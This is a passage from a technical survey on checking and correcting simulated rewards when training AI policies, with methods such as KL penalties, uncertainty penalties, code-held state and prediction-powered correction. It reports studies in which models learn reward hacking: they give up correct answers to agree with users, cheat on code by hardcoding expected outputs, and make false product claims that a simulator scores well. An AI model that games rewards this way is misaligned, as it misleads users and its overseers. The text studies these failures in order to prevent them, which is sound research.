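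Even this evidence has two limitations. The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so the policy model may have read about them before training. The fictional worlds make recall less likely, but their loopholes were planted. The researchers also knew about the historical loopholes when they built the environments, and may have described the consequences in a way that rewarded exploiting them. Liu and colleagues present SocioHack as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of the damage it would do in real institutions.

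## Methods for checking and correcting simulated rewards

Trainers can limit the damage from a simulator's errors by optimizing less aggressively for high scores, keeping the policy near situations covered by the simulator's data, or reducing how much the simulator has to generate. They can also compare a sample of its scores with real outcomes. None of these methods would fix badly written rules like SocioHack's.

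### Penalising distance from the starting model

The Kullback-Leibler penalty used in RLHF works with simulated rewards too. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty is

```
π(y | x)  ∝  π_start(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

Suppose again that one response in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 points, and that all other responses score the same. The share of responses that trigger the fault grows to 96% with β = 1, but only to 13% with β = 2. The stronger penalty also holds back real improvements. A response that really is one point better than the alternatives becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to them with β = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely with β = 2.

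Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured this trade-off using learned reward models instead of simulators. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Another counted how often it cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its code. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results included:

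| Training | Gives in to the user | Helpfulness score | Cheats on code | Passes separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with the penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with several reward models, averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

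The penalty prevented about 40% of the increase in giving in to users, but also removed about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. On code, it prevented a quarter of the increase in cheating but removed about 40% of the gain on the separate tests.

The auditor in the last row is Beigi and colleagues' own method. They train one model to find responses that fool the reward model and a classifier to recognise such responses from the reward model's internal activity. In later training, the classifier reduces the reward of suspicious responses. Trainers could try this with a simulator they run themselves, but commercial models used as simulators usually don't expose their internal activity.

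A fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model applies equally where the reward is reliable and where it is not. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends raising the penalty when the reward model's uncertainty is high and lowering it when uncertainty is low. Staying close to the starting model isn't always safer, though. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on recorded data led to more reward hacking when the models later trained on their own new outputs.

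### Short simulations from real starting points

Shorter simulations give errors less time to build up. At 98% accuracy per step, 94% of three-step rollouts contain no errors. Trainers can also start each simulation from a recorded real situation, so the first steps stay close to the simulator's data. For an assistant, they could take the first four messages of a real conversation and simulate only the next two turns.

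A short simulation leaves out later consequences. Simulating two more turns of a conversation may show whether a clarifying question helped, but not whether a finished job application led to an interview.

Simulators that stay accurate for longer may not produce better policies. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. One was trained with rollouts that varied in length with its uncertainty. Both models followed the true joint angles for 32 steps. The model trained with varying rollouts then remained coherent through 160 steps, while the other collapsed. Policies trained with the two models showed no clear difference.

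### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Trainers can also penalise only the actions whose simulated consequences are uncertain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to find these actions, which is to train several simulators and measure how much their predictions differ. Where they differ, an agent can plan more cautiously, simulate fewer steps or collect more real data.

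Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the uncertainty from the reward. If *u*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated error in predicting what follows action *a* in state *s*, then

```
penalised reward:   r_pen(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)
guarantee:          J_real(π) ≥ J_pen(π),   if u is never smaller than the true error
```

A prediction error can distort the policy's estimated value by at most the size of the error times the maximum possible future value. If the penalty λ*u* is at least this large at every step, the policy's real value can't be lower than its penalised value in the simulator.

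With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the theory gives λ = 9. If the simulator makes one event's probability 0.02 too high and another's 0.02 too low, the error *u* is 0.04 and the penalty for that step is 0.36 points, so a policy would need a large advantage to make the step worthwhile.

The guarantee depends on an upper limit for the error, which nobody knows in practice. Yu and colleagues trained several neural networks, each of which estimated the spread of its own predictions, and used the largest estimate as *u*. They set λ by hand.

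The tests of the method used simulated robots, with a physics program standing in for reality. The networks learned only from recordings of that program. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, policies averaged 36.7 over 12 data sets with the penalty and 23.5 without it. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12, although some results varied widely between runs.

The penalty helped most in a task that required new behaviour. The recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the policy had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The policy scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recording scored 2,312.

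*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter method, MOReL, which ends the rollout when the simulators disagree strongly. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty is more flexible because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations. But caution has a drawback in both methods. When *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reproduced the penalty, a larger λ narrowed the gap between predicted and evaluated reward but also lowered the predicted reward.

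The same idea can be applied to language models. Suppose that three simulators play out the purchase of a television that the assistant has falsely described as 8K. Two treat the claim as true and give a score of 1, while the third gives −1. The mean is 0.33, above the 0 that an honest assistant gets when the shop has nothing suitable. The scores lie an average of 0.89 from their mean, and subtracting half of this lowers the false claim's score to −0.11, below the honest assistant's 0. This takes three times as many simulations as using one simulator.

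*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts two kinds of uncertainty, one from disagreement between models and one from disagreement between annotators. Annotators can disagree even when the models agree, for instance because they want different things from the same answer.

### Errors that all the simulators share

If all three simulators had treated the 8K claim as true, the false answer would have scored 1 with no penalty. Simulators trained on similar text are likely to agree in this way. Beigi and colleagues say this is why a method based on disagreement between reward models missed many cases of sycophancy and cheating.

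In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much of simulators' error is shared. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the proportion choosing each answer with real survey results. Error common to all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in the errors. Disagreement between the models can't reveal this shared error, because shifting every model's answer by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged.

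Disagreement was a more reliable sign of an invalid estimate for differences between countries than for single countries. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was wrong by more than 10 percentage points, after allowing for chance. Given one invalid and one valid estimate for a single country, disagreement was higher for the invalid one 71% of the time. For estimates of the difference between two countries, it was higher for the invalid one 87% of the time. About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in these differences.

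Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels shared errors in the same way, but not those that favour one response.

Trainers can also use disagreement to decide which cases people should check. In Zerhoudi's data, sending the most disputed 20% of comparisons to people would have lowered the share of invalid results among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%. These figures exclude about half of all comparisons, which were too uncertain to classify. That is a small improvement for a lot of human work. At $10 each, having people repeat the most disputed fifth of 100,000 simulated conversations would cost $200,000. However, the study covers survey answers, and simulators may share more or less of their error when they play an assistant's users.

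According to *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), the usual estimates of a single simulator's uncertainty stay low for things outside its experience, because they are calculated from the simulator's own predictions. The paper proposes an estimate that is learned from experience and accumulates over a rollout, so the policy learns less from later, more uncertain steps.

### Virtual Taobao

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) trained a search engine for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, keeping its policy close to real behaviour and then testing it on real customers. The researchers first ran a random ranking policy on the live site and collected about 400 million records. They used these to train one model to generate customers and their searches, and another to predict whether a customer would buy something, turn the page or leave. The search engine's policy earned 1 point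 for each purchase.

Ordinary reinforcement learning easily produced policies that did well in the simulator and badly on the real site. Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled past behaviour. Each of the search engine's actions was a list of numbers, and most past actions had a small norm, meaning a small overall size. They therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

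```
r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / ( 1 + ρ × max( ‖a‖ − μ, 0 ) )
```

With ρ set to 1 and μ to 0.01, an action of size 0.01 keeps its full reward, while one of size 1.01 keeps half. Size is a crude measure of familiarity, since a small action can still differ from everything in the records.

On the live site, the constrained policy consistently sold more than the unconstrained one. Shi and colleagues also compared it with two policies that imitated successful past rankings. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages the constrained policy displayed, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the two imitation policies. The relative gain is 3% to 5%, although they give no margins of error. Few later projects with language models have tested a simulator-trained policy on real customers.

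A simulator can also go out of date. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's records, then tested it in simulators built from records a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random ranking shrank. A policy trained in a simpler kind of simulator did worse than random ranking in the simulator built from records a month later.

A similar constraint for an assistant would keep its responses close to the ones real users were replying to in the simulator's training data. The Kullback-Leibler penalty instead keeps them close to the starting model's responses, which may be quite different. For example, Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, while their assistants started from Qwen2.5. The simulator's reactions to an unfamiliar style of answer are therefore guesses.

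Constraints of this kind also limit how much a policy can improve, and they work best when the recorded behaviour is already good. On three of Yu and colleagues' data sets, recorded from a partly trained policy, a method that stays near recorded behaviour averaged 53.0, compared with 29.4 for the uncertainty penalty. But on the task of running at an angle, no method of this kind clearly beat the best recording.

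### Keeping the state in code

Another approach is to limit what the simulator can make up. *Web World Models* (2025) keeps the world's state and rules in ordinary web code and has a language model write only the descriptions. In one demonstration, code determines the structure of a galaxy, and the model adds characters and missions.

If a policy cancels an airline booking, for example, a program would, as in an executable environment, check the airline's rules and record the new status in a database. The language model would then write the airline's reply based on that status.

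The language model can still write a reply that contradicts the database, but the error does not carry over into later steps. A program can also check that the reply gives the correct status before the policy receives it. In the same design for shopping advice, a program would look up whether the purchased television has 8K, and the language model would write only the customer's reaction, so the assistant's claim could not change the product.

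Developers have to write the rules and fill the database, work that emulated environments were meant to avoid. Some systems automate part of this work. *Agent-World* (2026) builds databases and executable tools from web material and generates tasks that a program can check. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) uses fixed rules for some state changes and a language model for the rest.

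An easier option is to give the language model a detailed description of the starting state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that without one, its simulator became less accurate and training in it helped agents less. The description doesn't record later changes, however, so the model still has to track those itself.

Code can also restrict simulated users. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer has tools to observe and change the shared environment's state. According to the tau2-bench paper, this makes the customer more predictable and consistent. It doesn't make the customer's language or patience more realistic, and an agent can learn to exploit a predictable customer, as in *LOGIGEN*.

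### Correcting simulated scores with a small real sample

The methods so far try to prevent errors. Trainers can also measure the average error on a few real cases and subtract it from the simulated average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. It needs *N* cases scored only in simulation and a smaller number, *n*, scored both ways:

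```
corrected average = (average of the N simulated scores)
                    − (average of simulated score − real score, over the n pairs)

standard error    = √( s_sim² / N  +  s_diff² / n )
```

Here *s*_sim is the standard deviation of the simulated scores and *s*_diff is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that 1,000 simulated conversations score an average of 0.80. On 100 further cases scored both ways, the real score is lower by 0.12 on average. If the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, then

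```
corrected average = 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68
standard error    = √( 0.16 / 1,000 + 0.09 / 100 ) = √0.00106 ≈ 0.033
```

The 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.74, so the uncorrected average of 0.80 is clearly too high.

If the real scores also have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 100 real cases alone would give a standard error of 0.04. Reaching 0.033 without simulation would take about 150 real cases, so using the simulator saves about 50 real cases. Adding more simulated conversations would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.03 from the 100 pairs.

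The saving depends on whether the cases that score highly in simulation also score highly in reality. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of the differences would rise to 0.57 and the standard error to 0.058, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients might not provide a saving, since their success at naming conditions had no useful relationship with that of real people.

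Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on real robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, running robot policies in matching real and simulated scenes. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for about the same precision. They also describe a case in which the simulator differed too much from reality to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction for robots that handle objects.

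#### What an average correction leaves unchanged

Subtracting 0.12 from every reward would not change GRPO's comparisons within a group. The corrected average is useful for deciding whether a policy is good enough, or whether the latest version is better than the previous one, but it doesn't show which responses the simulator overrated.

A single correction can also be wrong for some kinds of task. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, lowering all the estimates would have improved them for moderately difficult tasks but worsened them for the hardest ones, where they were already too low.

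Separate corrections for different kinds of case can work better. Zerhoudi calculated the simulators' average error on each survey answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. When Zerhoudi randomly assigned the corrections to other questions, the mean error typically rose to 24.6 points. The improvement was largest for questions on which the simulators had made similar errors in every country.

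A trainer could measure errors separately for refunds, exchanges and cancellations in the same way. Each category would need its own real sample, and the correction would still miss errors that vary between responses to the same request. Correcting those errors requires real outcomes for different responses in comparable situations, the data that simulation was supposed to replace.

#### Why the correction has to be repeated

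The calculation assumes that the paired cases and the other simulated cases come from the same distribution, and further training breaks this assumption. Suppose the policy in the example keeps training until its simulated average reaches 0.90. The old correction would give an estimated real average of 0.78, an improvement of 0.10. But if the policy has learned to exploit the simulator, the difference between simulated and real scores may have grown to 0.30. Its real average would then be 0.60, lower than before the extra training.

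A fresh sample of 100 pairs would show that 0.78 is too high. It would be weaker evidence on whether the policy had got worse, because the difference between the old and new estimates has a standard error of about 0.046, so a drop of 0.08 could be due to chance. Detecting small changes therefore takes more real cases at every check.

The simulator must also not be trained on the cases used to correct it. If trainers fine-tune it on the 100 real outcomes, it will probably fit those cases unusually well, making the measured difference between simulated and real outcomes too small. They need to set aside some real cases or collect new ones. Testing the policy with other simulators costs less and can reveal some exploitation, but only tests with people can show how well an assistant works with them. Zhou and colleagues recommend such tests.

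### Mixing real and simulated interaction

Training can also include real interaction. In the method Yu and colleagues built on, the policy learns from both recorded real steps and short simulated rollouts. If the real environment is available, trainers keep collecting new data there to improve both the simulator and the policy. The new data cover the situations the current policy reaches, where an old simulator is most likely to be wrong. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls a simulator that trainers update alongside the policy a "co-evolving partner".

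Projects with language models have used very different amounts of real data:

| Project | How it combined the two | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, document retrieval | 30 simulated training steps, then 70 real ones | 70% of steps |
| Li and colleagues, science tasks and shopping | Real and simulated rollouts in one data set | 50% of rollouts |
| Chen and colleagues, DreamGym | Simulated training first, then real | Less than a tenth of what real-only training used |

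Li and colleagues, who also tested simulators in five text environments, compared four data sets for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter agent: 1,000 successful real rollouts, 1,000 successful simulated ones, 500 of each, and 1,000 of each. In SciWorld, the simulated rollouts worked as well as the real ones. The set with 1,000 of each did best, but it was also twice as large as the others, which may explain its advantage. The agents learned by imitating successful rollouts, which gave them less opportunity to exploit a simulator than reinforcement learning would have.

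The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a more cautious use of simulation to train a web research agent. The developers used simulation to produce early training data and try out training methods, then did the final training in the real environment. They say their simulated environment covers limited data and has a notable sim-to-real gap. This approach lets experiments fail in simulation, but it does not reduce the real interaction needed for final training.

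These projects don't establish a minimum share of real data. They measure that share in different ways, and the amount a trainer needs probably depends on how often the simulator is wrong in the situations the policy reaches. In most of them, the "real" data comes from a working tool or a benchmark's own program. Mixing in real people would cost more and take longer, especially if trainers had to wait for the results of those people's decisions before assigning a reward.
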